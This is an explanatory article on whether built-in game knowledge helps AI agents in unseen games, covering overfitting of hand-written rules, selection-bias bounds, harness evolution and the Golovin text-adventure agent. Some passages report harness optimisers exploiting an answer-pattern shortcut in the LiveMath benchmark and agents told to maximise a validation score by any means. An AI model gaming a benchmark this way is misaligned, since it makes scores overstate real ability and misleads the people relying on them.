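# Does built-in game knowledge help AI agents in games they were not designed for?

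## What is built-in game knowledge, and what counts as generalising?

Built-in game knowledge is anything about games that people put into a program before it starts to play. It can be a special mode for fights, a list of useful commands, a setting tuned on particular games or a page of advice for a language model.

A chess program plays only chess, so its designers can safely build in all the chess they know. A general-purpose agent is a program that should work across many games without people adapting it to each one. Built-in knowledge is less obviously useful to such an agent, because what holds in the games its designers worked with may not hold in the next one. Researchers have tested whether it helps in text adventures, Atari console games, the dungeon game NetHack and puzzle games that organisers keep hidden.

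### Agents, environments and scores

A small browser game can illustrate the basic terms. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built it for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). The player uses the arrow keys to steer a figure across platforms and up ladders, past spikes and a pink enemy. The figure must pick up a key and then reach a door, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. Touching the enemy, jumping on the spikes or falling off the lowest platform resets the game.

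The program that plays is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (here, the picture on the screen) and chooses an action (an arrow key). The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which in this game is zero until the end. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives a probability to each possible action for any history of observations.

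Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which the agent improves its policy by trial and error. The quantity it tries to increase is the return, the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 now. With γ at 0.9, it is worth less than 0.00003, and an agent in the key-and-door game would have almost no reason to go for the key. Choosing γ therefore involves an assumption about how far ahead the game requires a player to look.

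A policy can be learned, but a programmer can also write one by hand, such as "walk towards the key; if the enemy is close, jump". A language model can serve as a policy if a program shows it the screen and turns its replies into key presses.

Experimenters compare agents by score, usually the game's own points or the share of tasks completed. They also set a step budget, the maximum number of actions an agent may take. For example, *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 100 steps in each of 122 text-adventure tasks, where the player reads descriptions and types short commands such as "get lamp". Experimenters often compare a designed agent with a random baseline, an agent that picks at random from a short fixed list of actions, to see whether the design improves the score at all.

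### Where designers put knowledge

Knowledge can enter at almost any point between the game and the agent's choice of action.

- Observations and features: most Atari agents receive the screen shrunk from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84, in grey, with four frames stacked together, as Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) describe in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.
- The action list: a text-adventure agent may choose from commands its designers found useful, such as "open door", instead of composing its own.
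- Rewards: designers of Atari agents often clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that a 10-point bonus and a 1,000-point bonus count the same.
- Tuned settings: many Atari agents repeat each chosen action exactly four times, a number that researchers tuned on Atari games.
- Special-case rules: Golovin, a program for text adventures, has a "battle mode" for fights.
- Search heuristics: Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, gave their Pokémon agent a route planner that treats ledges as passable in one direction only.
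- Prompts and tools: Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a language model that plays Pokémon Blue with the help of a tool for the game's boulder puzzles.

Prompts and tools are part of an agent's harness, which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines as all the code, configuration and execution logic other than the model. A harness can contain a lot of game knowledge. In the Pokémon Blue case, the model receives data read directly from the game's memory, along with a few gameplay tips. It can also call a pathfinder and a "boulder puzzle strategist", which are both copies of the model with specialised prompts. The pathfinder might be useful in many games with a map, but the strategist is useful only for boulder puzzles.

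Removing all such knowledge is hard. Cui and colleagues wanted to measure models without a human expert's domain knowledge, but even in a prompt of only a few lines they told the model that the aim is the highest score, that commands are short phrases and that typing "help" may list them. Ashok and colleagues gave their agent no facts about where anything is in a particular Pokémon game, but they did give it the goal of winning eight badges and a vocabulary of screen tiles that includes tall grass. Both are knowledge of the Pokémon series, and whether that counts as built in for a given test depends on which games the test covers.

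Researchers test what a component contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove the component, leave everything else unchanged and measure the score again.

### Knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining

Language models instead get game knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text from a huge collection that includes strategy guides, fan wikis and walkthroughs. Cui and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect this knowledge directly, so it is hard to tell whether a model that wanders around a game is wasting steps or learning something it did not know.

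Researchers can ask a model what it knows about a game. Ashok and colleagues wrote 100 short questions on how to progress in each of four Pokémon games. Red and Crystal are official releases, while Brown and Prism are fan-made and have far less written about them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol answered every question on the official games correctly, but only 29% on each fan-made game. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered 97% correctly on Red and 93% on Crystal, but only 8% on Brown and 16% on Prism.

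The difference also showed in play. On the first frame of Pokémon Red, their agent, running on Gemini-3.6-Flash, planned to walk out of the first town to trigger a particular scene with Professor Oak. Within 100 rounds of its program loop, it had its first Pokémon and had reached the next city. In Pokémon Brown, the same agent wandered between houses and never left the starting town. The games' layout may explain some of this contrast, since the player in Brown has to walk to a neighbouring town to get a first Pokémon. But the agent's plan on the first frame of Red can hardly have come from anything on the screen.

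Knowledge from pretraining differs from knowledge a designer writes for one game in ways that matter for testing. Nobody selected the pretraining text to help with Pokémon Red. It covers thousands of games, in proportion to how much people have written about them, and the model has that knowledge in every game it plays. Researchers can't remove it the way they can delete a battle mode and run the program again. The nearest substitute is the comparison Ashok and colleagues made between well-documented games and close relatives that few people have written about.

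### How far away is the new game?

Development games are the games designers use to build and tune an agent. Held-out games are test games that were not used to design, tune or train it. An agent overfits when it fits peculiarities of the development games, so it scores better on them than on other games. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, which is the score on development games minus the score on held-out games. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting the gap only alongside the held-out score, because an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The gap is also misleading if the held-out games are easier or harder than the development games.

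However, "held-out" tests vary in how much they differ from training. The smallest difference is a new level of the same game. In Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels, researchers normally train an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and then test it on the full range of levels. The game's rules and look stay the same, so a rule of thumb such as "avoid the spikes" should still be useful.

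A new game of the same kind is a bigger change than a new level. The General Video Game Playing Competition, which Togelius helped to design, tests each entry on ten arcade-style games that only the organisers have seen. Avoiding spikes may still help in some of them, but another game could use the same picture for something worth collecting. Sequels fall between a new level and a new game. Ashok and colleagues let agents practise on the first game of a series, such as the Zelda game Link's Awakening, and also test them on a later one.

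The most distant test of generalising is a different kind of task. Hessel and colleagues applied settings developed for Atari to 28 physical control problems, in which the agent outputs continuous values and receives no screen images.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) draws a similar scale, from no generalisation through local and broad to extreme. He classes success on unseen levels of a known game as local. A result at one distance is weak evidence about the next, so a claim that an agent "generalises" means little unless the reader knows which distance was tested.

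### A fixed player or a retrained method

Testing on new games can mean two different experiments. In one, a finished agent plays the new game with no further training, which Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot policy transfer. In the other, researchers use an existing learning method with the same settings to train a new agent from scratch on the new game, then report how well that agent ends up playing. Hessel and colleagues did this with the control tasks, changing only what the new format of observations and actions required.

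The two can involve very different amounts of practice. In Dubey and colleagues' study, a reinforcement learner needed about 4 million actions to solve a simpler variant of their key-and-door game, while people needed about 3,000. A retrained method can therefore take millions of actions in a "new" game before anyone scores it. This tests whether the method's settings, features and rewards, which stay the same, work in the new game, but not whether the behaviour learned in the old games would.

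Hand-written programs are fixed players because they have nothing to retrain. Most language-model agents are also fixed, in that the model does not change. A fixed player can still adapt within a game if its policy takes the whole history into account, as when a model keeps notes on what has killed it so far.

### Developer-aware generalisation

So far "new" has meant new to the program, a definition Chollet argues is too lenient. He distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which means handling situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which means handling situations new to both the system and its developer.

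Hand-written rules show why games that are new to the program must be distinguished from games that are new to its programmer. Suppose a programmer studies twenty games, writes rules that handle them and then runs the program on the same twenty. Every game is new to the program, which has never trained on anything, but the score reflects what the programmer learned from studying them. Only games that the programmer had not seen either would show whether the rules generalise.

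This rests on Chollet's broader argument that developers can give a system skill at a task through either unlimited training data or unlimited hard-coded knowledge, as in the chess computer Deep Blue. The system's score then reflects real skill at that task but is weak evidence of how it would do at others. Togelius saw this happen in a car-racing contest. Early entries trained neural networks to keep the car on the track. Most of the best later entries used hand-crafted methods for that, and used learning only to pick up the shape of the track. He also objects to the standard Atari games as a test of generality, because everyone knows them and researchers can tune a whole system to suit them.

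Pretraining makes the standard harder to apply. The person who writes a harness may never have played Pokémon Red, but the model inside it has been trained on walkthroughs of the game. For a language-model agent, a game is therefore new in Chollet's sense only if it was absent from both the training text and the designer's experience. This is one reason *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses purpose-built games that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private.

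### What knowledge saves and what it costs

Hessel and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance and generality, in which stronger assumptions can speed up learning but can also limit where a method is usable. In their experiment, components that adapt during training did better on average on the control tasks than the fixed Atari settings. On Atari, however, clipping rewards worked clearly better than the adaptive replacement.

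Every agent that generalises relies on the assumption that new games will resemble old ones in some respect. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can always construct a set of games in which experience with some is useless in the others.

The key-and-door game gives a rough estimate of both sides of the trade-off for human players. Dubey and colleagues had 120 participants play each version. Participants took 1.8 minutes on average with the normal graphics. They took 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders, so that nothing looked like a key or a spike. They took 6.1 minutes with misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream in place of the enemy and the spikes. Hiding every visual cue about objects raised the time to about 20 minutes.

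If the plain blocks represent having no knowledge of what objects mean, correct knowledge saved 2.5 minutes and wrong knowledge added 1.8. If the knowledge is correct in a share p of new games, it saves an average of 2.5p − 1.8(1 − p) minutes per game, which is positive when p is above about 0.42. On these figures, knowledge could save time on average even if it were wrong more often than right.

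People drop a mistaken belief about a game after dying in it a few times, but a program with a fixed rule may repeat the same mistake until it runs out of steps. If a wrong belief wasted 18 minutes instead of 1.8, the built-in knowledge would have to fit about 88% of new games to save time on average.

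## How can a hand-written rule overfit when nothing is trained?

A hand-written rule can overfit because its designer fits it to the games used during development. Suppose a programmer gives a text-adventure agent the rule "if a monster appears, attack it until it is dead" and runs the agent on twenty development games. The programmer keeps the rule if the average score rises, or deletes it and tries another if the score falls. The rules the programmer keeps therefore depend on the scores in those twenty games, much as a neural network's weights depend on its training data.

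The development score can then overstate how well the agent will do elsewhere, for two reasons. Some rules are selected because they helped by chance in the twenty games. Others really do help in games like those twenty, but later games are of a different kind. Adding more development games of the same kind reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help when later games are different.

### Where the idea comes from

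Falkenauer (1998) warned that researchers who concentrate on one set of benchmark problems can easily produce methods of little practical use, a problem he called method overfitting. Gent (1999) replied in *A Response to "On method overfitting"* that general methods can overfit to benchmarks just as special-purpose ones can.

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defines evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation but not in the target distribution, the range of conditions the method is intended for. The familiar kind is data overfitting, in which a learned function fits one sample of data too closely. In environment overfitting, the method itself fits one environment too closely, which can happen without any learning. The paper's example is Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to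 rock back and forth to get up a hill. The best policy is well known, so a programmer could write it into the agent. That agent would beat every agent that has to learn the task, but it would be useless for almost anything else.

Whiteson and colleagues considered reinforcement learning especially prone to overfitting because designers usually have the test environment on their own computers. Designers can try as many features and settings as they like, and they learn more about the final test conditions from each trial. Whiteson and colleagues thought this bias was usually unintentional.

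Language models can now do the programmer's work. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies harness evolution, in which one model repeatedly rewrites the harness around a player model after reading the player's scores. The player's weights stay fixed. One test environment was ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a counter. The smallest player solved none of the 50 development games with its original harness. The harness then grew from 66 lines of code to 503, including a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes such as "to heat something, use the microwave". The finished harness was an ordinary rule-based program that solved all 50 games without calling the player model once.

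### How much does picking the best version inflate its score?

Suppose a designer compares K versions of an agent that are all equally good over the whole range of games they are meant for. Their average scores on a sample of n games will still differ, both because of random events during play and because of which games were sampled. For example, a rule about lamps looks better if several of the sampled games happen to start in the dark. Assume each version's score varies from game to game by its own independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. An easy game that raises every version's score equally doesn't matter, because it doesn't affect which version wins.

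Averaging over n games reduces the noise in each version's mean to σ = s/√n. The designer keeps the version with the highest mean. Call the amount by which that mean exceeds the true value M. For any positive number λ,

e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ K · e^(λ²σ²/2)

The left-hand step holds because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The right-hand step replaces the largest of K terms with the sum of all K, each of which has a known average under the normal distribution. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λσ²/2. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K)/σ, which gives

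E[M] ≤ s · √(2 ln K / n)

Suppose a designer tests 50 equally good versions of a rule on 20 games, with noise of 5 points per game. The bound on the winner's expected lead over the versions' true average is 3.1 points, and the exact value for normal noise is about 2.5. This lead is luck, so the designer should expect it to disappear in new games.

The bound depends much more on the number of games than on the number of versions tried. Trying 5,000 versions instead of 50 raises it only from 3.1 to 4.6 points, while using 80 games instead of 20 halves it.

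In practice the inflation is often smaller than this, because versions that share most of their code also share most of their noise, and a version that really is better will often win for that reason. But K has to include every version the designer discarded, and published papers seldom report those. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) counted each set of implementation choices, down to the learning rate, as a separate algorithm. Their 2011 experiment compared 3,024 configurations of each type of agent on 25 tuning environments. Under the assumptions above, the winner's mean could be inflated by up to 0.8s, so they had good reason to score the winners again on 100 fresh environments.

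Designers of rule-based agents usually add rules one at a time rather than choosing among fifty finished versions, but lucky gains in the score still add up. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a designer tries ten useless rules. Each changes the average development score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the designer keeps only the rules that raise it. Counting rejected rules as zero, each rule tried adds 0.2 points on average. The finished agent has about five useless rules, all of which appeared to help in testing, and a development score about 2 points too high.

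In a real case from automatic harness design, selection is the most likely explanation for a gain that did not carry over to other tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When they evolved and scored harnesses on the same tasks, the average success rate over three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When they evolved harnesses on 45 of the tasks and scored them on 34 others, it stayed at 63.2%. Both sets came from the same benchmark, so a change in the kind of task is unlikely to explain the missing gain. But the original gain was only about two points, and a difference that small could be noise in either experiment.

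The effect of selection can also appear over successive versions. *EMHO* (2026) optimises harnesses for agents that navigate and handle objects. In several of its runs, later versions kept improving or held steady on the development tasks while their held-out scores levelled off or fell.

### Designers who read the results as they go

The formula assumes that all K versions are written before any is scored. In practice, designers look at the results before deciding what to write next, so the number of versions they might have written is far larger than the number they ran.

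*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) shows how to count the agents a designer could have produced. Suppose the designer submits 50 versions and learns only whether each one beat the best so far. If the final version is the seventh to set a record, there are about 14 million possible histories of records. Each could have produced a different agent, so the count used in the bound is 14 million. This bound also depends on the square root of a logarithm divided by n, but it requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1, not that the noise is normal or the versions independent. With 5,000 test examples, it limits the error in the seventh record-holder's score to 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 20 games instead, it allows an error of 74 points, which is too large to be useful.

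In practice, large benchmarks have shown less overfitting than these worst cases. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites earlier studies that collected new test images for well-known vision benchmarks. Absolute accuracy shifted, but models that had improved on the old images had mostly improved on the new ones too. A review of more than a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions also found little sign of severe overfitting.

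Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods can usually be described so briefly that the description can include few peculiarities of the test data. They had a language-model agent develop machine-learning models against a validation set, then gave a summary of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) to a fresh agent that had never seen that set. The fresh agent largely matched the original results. They then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, but this gap disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short summary.

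This is only partly reassuring for hand-written game agents. A list of fifty special cases takes many more words than a rule such as "try every exit before going back". Game suites are also small, and their designers usually see a separate score for every game. Allouah and Duchi found that such detail affects how large a test set must be. If a benchmark has one overall ranking, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If users can choose how to weight its criteria and there are at least about log k of them, the test set has to grow with the square root of k. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, feedback by task produced a gap of 8.4 points between scores on reused and held-out data, compared with 4.1 points when the attacker saw only record-setting overall scores. It is still unknown how often ordinary development causes such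 gaps.

Restricting how often developers can run a benchmark limits the problem. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists unlimited runs as one of 57 ways a benchmark can fail, and rates the severity at 0.8 out of 1. But selection also happens across a field, when researchers publish and build on the methods that did well on a shared benchmark. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) raises this concern about a set of StarCraft battles that many papers on teams of agents have reused.

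### When the new games are of a different kind

A rule can also fail without any luck being involved. Suppose it gains g points in the share p of games that it suits, and costs c points in the rest. Its average value is

pg − (1 − p)c

which is zero at p = c/(g + c). This is the same trade-off as in the key-and-door game, with points in place of minutes. Take a fight rule that gains 4 points where attacking is right and costs 1 point in wasted moves elsewhere. It breaks even at p = 0.2. If half of the development games suit it, it is worth +1.5 points there. If only a tenth of later games do, it is worth −0.5 points in those. These numbers are illustrations too.

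More development games would not have helped the designer notice the problem. With 20 games, half of them suited to the rule on average, the rule's measured value would be 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. With 2,000 such games, the standard error would fall to 0.06, and the designer would be nearly certain of a figure that is correct for those games but wrong for the later ones. Only games from a different source, with a different p, could reveal the problem.

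One example is LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. In 21 of its 35 development questions, one option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven. This stronger-result option was the right answer all 21 times. Ding and colleagues tried three systems for harness evolution, and all three found the shortcut of choosing it. The held-out questions had the same quirk. One harness, built around a very small model, correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. More questions from the same source would have made the rule look even more reliable.

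Developers usually guard against overfitting through selection by choosing between versions on a separate validation set. In the same study, this raised held-out scores by an average of about 8 points on ALFWorld and a set of software-repair tasks, but by only 0.8 points on LiveMath, where the validation questions shared the quirk.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an experiment that seems to show both problems. A language model revised a coding agent's harness using three tasks picked at random from one family. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks in the family, but did not clearly rise in unrelated families. Because the three tasks were picked at random, selection is the natural explanation for the drop from 0.12 to 0.06. The loss of the remaining gain in unrelated families suggests an effect from the change in tasks. However, three tasks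 are a very small sample, and they may have had more room for improvement.

A change of setting doesn't always lower scores much. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a harness for GAIA2, a benchmark for assistant agents, that was optimised in one simulated world and tested in another. It scored 57.4%, which was 5.9 points above the original harness and close to the 58.6% from a separate run in which the simulated world stayed the same.

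Whether a rule that fails elsewhere is overfitted depends on what it was meant to do. Whiteson and colleagues define fitting as specialising in the target distribution while doing worse on everything else, and overfitting as specialising in the evaluation while doing worse on the target. The 503-line ALFWorld program is a borderline case. Harnesses of this kind were nearly perfect on held-out ALFWorld games, including types of chore missing from the development games, so if the target is ALFWorld, the program fits it well. Ding and colleagues have a broader target and classify the program's whole gain as overfitting. They expect its recipes to fail on unfamiliar tasks after even small changes, because it relies on matching fixed phrases. The broader target is the right one for a general-purpose agent, but a designer should state the target before the test.

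Designers can also lower c by making a rule check whether it applies. In their 2011 experiment, Whiteson and colleagues varied the range of the numbers an agent observes. An agent that worked out the range during play did about as well as one that was given the exact range in advance, and clearly better than one with a fixed range wide enough for every case. They had designed the environments to favour adaptation, so the result shows only that a test with varied environments can reveal such a benefit. In a single environment, the designer could have looked up the range and written it into the agent.

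### Overfitting or harder test games?

Running a random baseline on both sets takes little compute and helps check whether a lower held-out score comes from harder games. Suppose an agent scores 30 points on development games and 20 on held-out ones. If random play scores 10 on both, there is no sign that the held-out games are harder, and overfitting becomes the more likely explanation. If random play scores 15 on the development games and 5 on the held-out ones, the agent beats it by 15 points on both sets, and harder games could account for the whole drop. Measured by ratio, however, the agent does better on the held-out games, where it scores four times as much as random play, compared with twice as much on the development games. Experimenters should therefore choose between differences and ratios before they see the results.

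Random play is a crude gauge of difficulty. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) reports several simple baselines for Atari games. In Zaxxon, random play scored 0, as did repeating any single action, while a human beginner scored 820. If random play scores 0 in two games, those scores can't be used to tell which game is harder. In Asterix, random play scored 288, but repeating the best single action scored 650, slightly more than the beginner's 620.

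A better comparison is the same agent without the added knowledge, again on both sets. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) made this comparison on hard Terminal-Bench tasks. The unmodified agent solved 62.5% of the original tasks and 56.8% of a larger set that added new ones, so the larger set was somewhat harder. An optimiser called GEPA then used the original tasks to rewrite the agent's prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons named after individual tasks. The rewritten agent solved 70.8% of the original tasks but 54.5% of the larger set. It dropped 16.3 points, compared with 5.7 for the unmodified agent, and greater difficulty does not readily explain the extra 10.6 points. The researchers ran each task only twice, and their company makes a competing optimiser, which came out best in the study.

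Where many agents have played the same games, researchers can estimate difficulty directly. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, borrowed a model from educational testing and applied it to Atari and to the General Video Game competition. In its simpler form, an agent of ability θ succeeds at a game of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

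where a measures how sharply the game separates strong agents from weak ones. A negative a marks a game at which stronger agents do worse. An agent that succeeds in its development games but fails in held-out games of the same estimated difficulty has probably overfitted. However, the estimates depend on which agents are in the sample. If designers tuned all of them on the same development games, those games will look easier than they are.

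## Did Golovin's battle mode help in text adventures it was not built for?

The published evidence does not show whether battle mode helped Golovin in games it was not built for. Golovin is the text-adventure program whose battle mode was the earlier example of a special-case rule. Its designers found that it scored better with battle mode than without it on the games they were using to develop and evaluate it. But on 20 games they had not used, Golovin scored slightly less than a program that typed random commands. The organisers of that test thought battle mode might have overfitted, but they never ran Golovin without it.

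### How Golovin chose a command

Kostka, Kwiecień and colleagues (2017), in *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent*, set out to build an agent that could play any text adventure written for people. These games do not list the commands they accept, so an agent must compose its own. Kostka and colleagues collected about 250,000 command patterns, such as "kill man with sword", from walkthroughs, tutorials and the text of decompiled games. They also trained a model of word similarity on 3,000 fantasy books, because many text adventures are set in fantasy worlds.

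In each location, Golovin picks out the nouns in the description and in its inventory. It finds patterns that contain those nouns or similar words, then swaps in the game's own words to form commands. It scores each command by multiplying the pattern's frequency in the collection by several factors, such as how similar the swapped words are. It then picks a command at random, giving higher-scoring commands a greater chance. In the game Detective, for example, "get gun" scored 0.174 and "fire gun" scored 0.025 in a closet with a gun on the floor, so Golovin was about seven times as likely to pick up the gun as to fire it.

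Five generators propose commands, and Golovin uses the first one in this order that has anything to offer:

1. Battle mode proposes fighting commands, once a fight has begun.
2. Gathering items tries to take the objects named in a new area.
3. Inventory commands try out an object the agent has just picked up.
4. General actions apply the pattern method to everything in the description.
5. Movement leaves for another area, using a map that the agent draws as it goes.

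If a command leaves the game's description unchanged, Golovin normally treats it as a failure and blacklists it in that location until the inventory changes. When the character dies, Golovin restarts the game and avoids the last commands of its earlier lives. At the end, it replays the sequence of commands that earned the most points, and the score from that replay is its result.

### What battle mode did

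Before Kostka and colleagues added battle mode, Golovin mostly died by walking carelessly into an enemy or by taking too long to find a command that would save it. They chose five verbs by hand (attack, kill, fight, shoot and punch) and tagged about 70 of the most frequent patterns containing one of them. Battle mode starts when Golovin chooses a tagged command. From then on, it strongly prefers fighting commands and repeats the same one several times even if it fails, because in many games a player has to hit an opponent repeatedly to win. It also avoids commands such as "look" and "examine", which would waste a turn.

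Kostka and colleagues give an example from Zork III, where a hooded figure with a sword blocks the way to the northeast. Golovin typed "examine figure", and the figure struck it. Golovin had a sword, and its word model placed "man" close to "figure", so it adapted the pattern "kill man with sword" to "kill figure with sword". This command switched on battle mode. The blow wounded the figure and raised Golovin's score, and the agent attacked again.

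Here the enemy had already struck, but Golovin enters battle mode whenever it chooses a fighting command, even if nothing has attacked it. If it happened to pick "attack" against a harmless character, it would spend turns repeating a useless command that the blacklist would otherwise have stopped. Kostka and colleagues recognised the problem and planned to make battle mode more sensitive to the situation.

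### The designers' own evidence

Golovin had many settings, such as how many synonyms to consider and how many commands to try before moving on. Kostka and colleagues tuned them on 20 games with Spearmint, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to test. Golovin often scored nothing at all, so they added a bonus of 0.2 for any positive score. If an agent scores in a share f of the games and collects an average fraction m of the available points, its tuning score is

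0.2f + m

and a perfect agent would get 1.2. Over some hours of tuning, Golovin's score rose from 0.02 to 0.08.

The bonus makes this fourfold increase hard to interpret. An agent that earned a negligible number of points in two of the 20 games would score 0.02, and one that did so in eight would score 0.08. The tuning may therefore have done little more than help Golovin earn a first point in a few more games.

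Kostka and colleagues then compared four versions of the agent, with battle mode and the map each switched on or off. They concluded that the map helped to some extent and that battle mode was "undoubtedly useful". They reported scores as percentages of the best version's score. Their introduction describes testing each component on 50 games, but their experiments section defines performance as the average on the 20 tuning games. If they used the 20, they measured battle mode on the same games they had used to tune the other settings. They also kept those settings at their tuned values in every version, so any value that suited an agent with battle mode would have put the versions without it at a disadvantage.

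Another of their ablations suggests that such rankings could easily change. They tested Golovin with commands from every combination of walkthroughs, tutorials and decompiled games. Walkthroughs and tutorials together did best, narrowly ahead of all three sources combined. In a previous version of the same experiment, all three combined had done best.

The 50 games came from a rival project at Brigham Young University. Fulda, Ricks and colleagues (2017) had used them in *What can you do with a rock?* to test BYU-Agent, which uses word associations in Wikipedia to find sensible verbs for each noun, such as "duel" and "wield" for "sword". Kostka and colleagues adopted the same games as a fixed test set. To guard against overfitting, they kept all data related to the games out of the command collection and the language models.

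Golovin scored higher than BYU-Agent in 12 games and lower in 11, they tied in one, and neither scored in the other 26. BYU-Agent had far more practice. It played each game for 1,000 rounds of 1,000 steps, and only its best round counted, while Golovin had 1,000 steps in total. In the published results, Golovin averaged about 2.6% of the maximum score over the 50 games and BYU-Agent about 2.8%. BYU-Agent earned more than two-fifths of its total in Detective.

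Kostka and colleagues did not test a random agent. In Detective, Golovin averaged 71 points out of 360. A random agent averaged 114 in the same game when Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues (2019) later tested one in *NAIL*. Golovin's near tie with BYU-Agent therefore doesn't show that either was better than random play.

### Contests with a single game

A group at the University of York ran the Text-Based Adventure AI Competition in 2016, 2017 and 2018. For the first contest, a game designer without formal training in AI wrote a new game, which the organisers hoped would favour no particular approach. BYU-Agent won with 18 points out of 100, according to the competition's *2016 Competition Results and Future Plans* (2016). The points for each puzzle depended on how many actions it needed and how common the required verb was. The organisers kept the game secret so that they could use it again.

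In 2017, BYU-Agent beat both Golovin and CARL, a newer agent from the Brigham Young team. Golovin and CARL tied, so the judges again used their own opinion of each agent's "freedom from a priori bias" to separate them. The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition's *2018 Submission Instructions* (2018) record that this put CARL second and Golovin third. Golovin lost a place because the judges thought it had more built-in knowledge.

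In *The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition* (2018), Atkinson, Baier and colleagues later called the single-game format flawed. Golovin and CARL had both scored zero because neither could solve the first puzzle, which the organisers had assumed was simple. In many text adventures, a player who is stuck on one puzzle can't reach the rest of the game, so failing an early puzzle can hide an agent's other abilities. The organisers also came to think that their game favoured agents like BYU-Agent.

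### Twenty unseen games

For 2018 the organisers downloaded 20 text adventures by different authors. Some were former commercial releases and others were entries in writing competitions. All reported a numerical score, and none was among the 50 games the Golovin and BYU teams had used. Each agent had 1,000 steps per game. The main measure was completion, the percentage of available points an agent earned, averaged over the games.

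The organisers reran the three older agents and added a new entry, NAIL, which maps the game world and passes control between modules for tasks such as picking things up. The baseline agent chose at random from eight commands: the four compass directions, "take all", "yes", "no" and "verbose", which asks for full descriptions.

Golovin scored 1.45%, below random play at 1.66%. Only NAIL did better than random play, at 2.56%. CARL scored 1.59% and BYU-Agent 0.79%. Golovin earned at least one point in 31% of the games, compared with 34% for random play and 45.5% for NAIL. Many of the points came just from starting a game, typing "get all" in the first scene or walking in a compass direction.

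BYU-Agent scored low partly because the contest rules gave agents no chance to practise on a game. The published version of BYU-Agent learned by playing each game many times.

Language models have since far surpassed all these agents. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 54 text adventures from Jericho, the collection that the NAIL team had used for development. With no special mode for fights, it completed 24.9% in 100 steps and 66.9% in 500. But it had another kind of game knowledge, as its reasoning summary for the first step of Zork I included the claim that it knew the classic walkthrough.

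### The same agents on 56 other games

Golovin's score of 1.45% can't show overfitting unless it is compared with its score on other games. Hausknecht and colleagues provided such a score by running all five agents on the 56 games they had used to develop NAIL, averaging sixteen runs per game. The drops and leads below are calculated from the two sets of published averages.

| Agent | 56 games (%) | 20 unseen games (%) | Drop | Lead over random, 56 games | Lead over random, 20 games |
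|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYU-Agent | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.32 | −0.57 | −0.87 |
| Golovin | 2.37 | 1.45 | 0.92 | +0.69 | −0.21 |
| CARL | 2.16 | 1.59 | 0.57 | +0.48 | −0.07 |
| NAIL | 3.72 | 2.56 | 1.16 | +2.04 | +0.90 |
| Random | 1.68 | 1.66 | 0.02 | n/a | n/a |

Random play scored almost the same on both sets, so there is no sign that the unseen games were harder for an agent without a strategy. Every designed agent did worse on the unseen games. NAIL lost the most points, but Golovin lost the largest share of its score, 39%. Golovin fell from second place to fourth, and from well above random play to slightly below it.

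Only NAIL's drop is strictly a generalisation gap, because only NAIL's designers developed their agent on all 56 games. At least 16 of the 56 were also among the 50 games that Kostka and colleagues used, but others may have been as new to Golovin as the contest games were.

The random agents also differed. Hausknecht and colleagues' version chose from 11 commands, including "up", "down", "look" and "inventory", but not "no" or "verbose". In both lists, a little under two-thirds of the commands move the player or pick things up, so this difference may have had little effect. But nobody ran the same random agent on both sets, so 1.68 and 1.66 could be this close partly by coincidence.

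### Was battle mode to blame?

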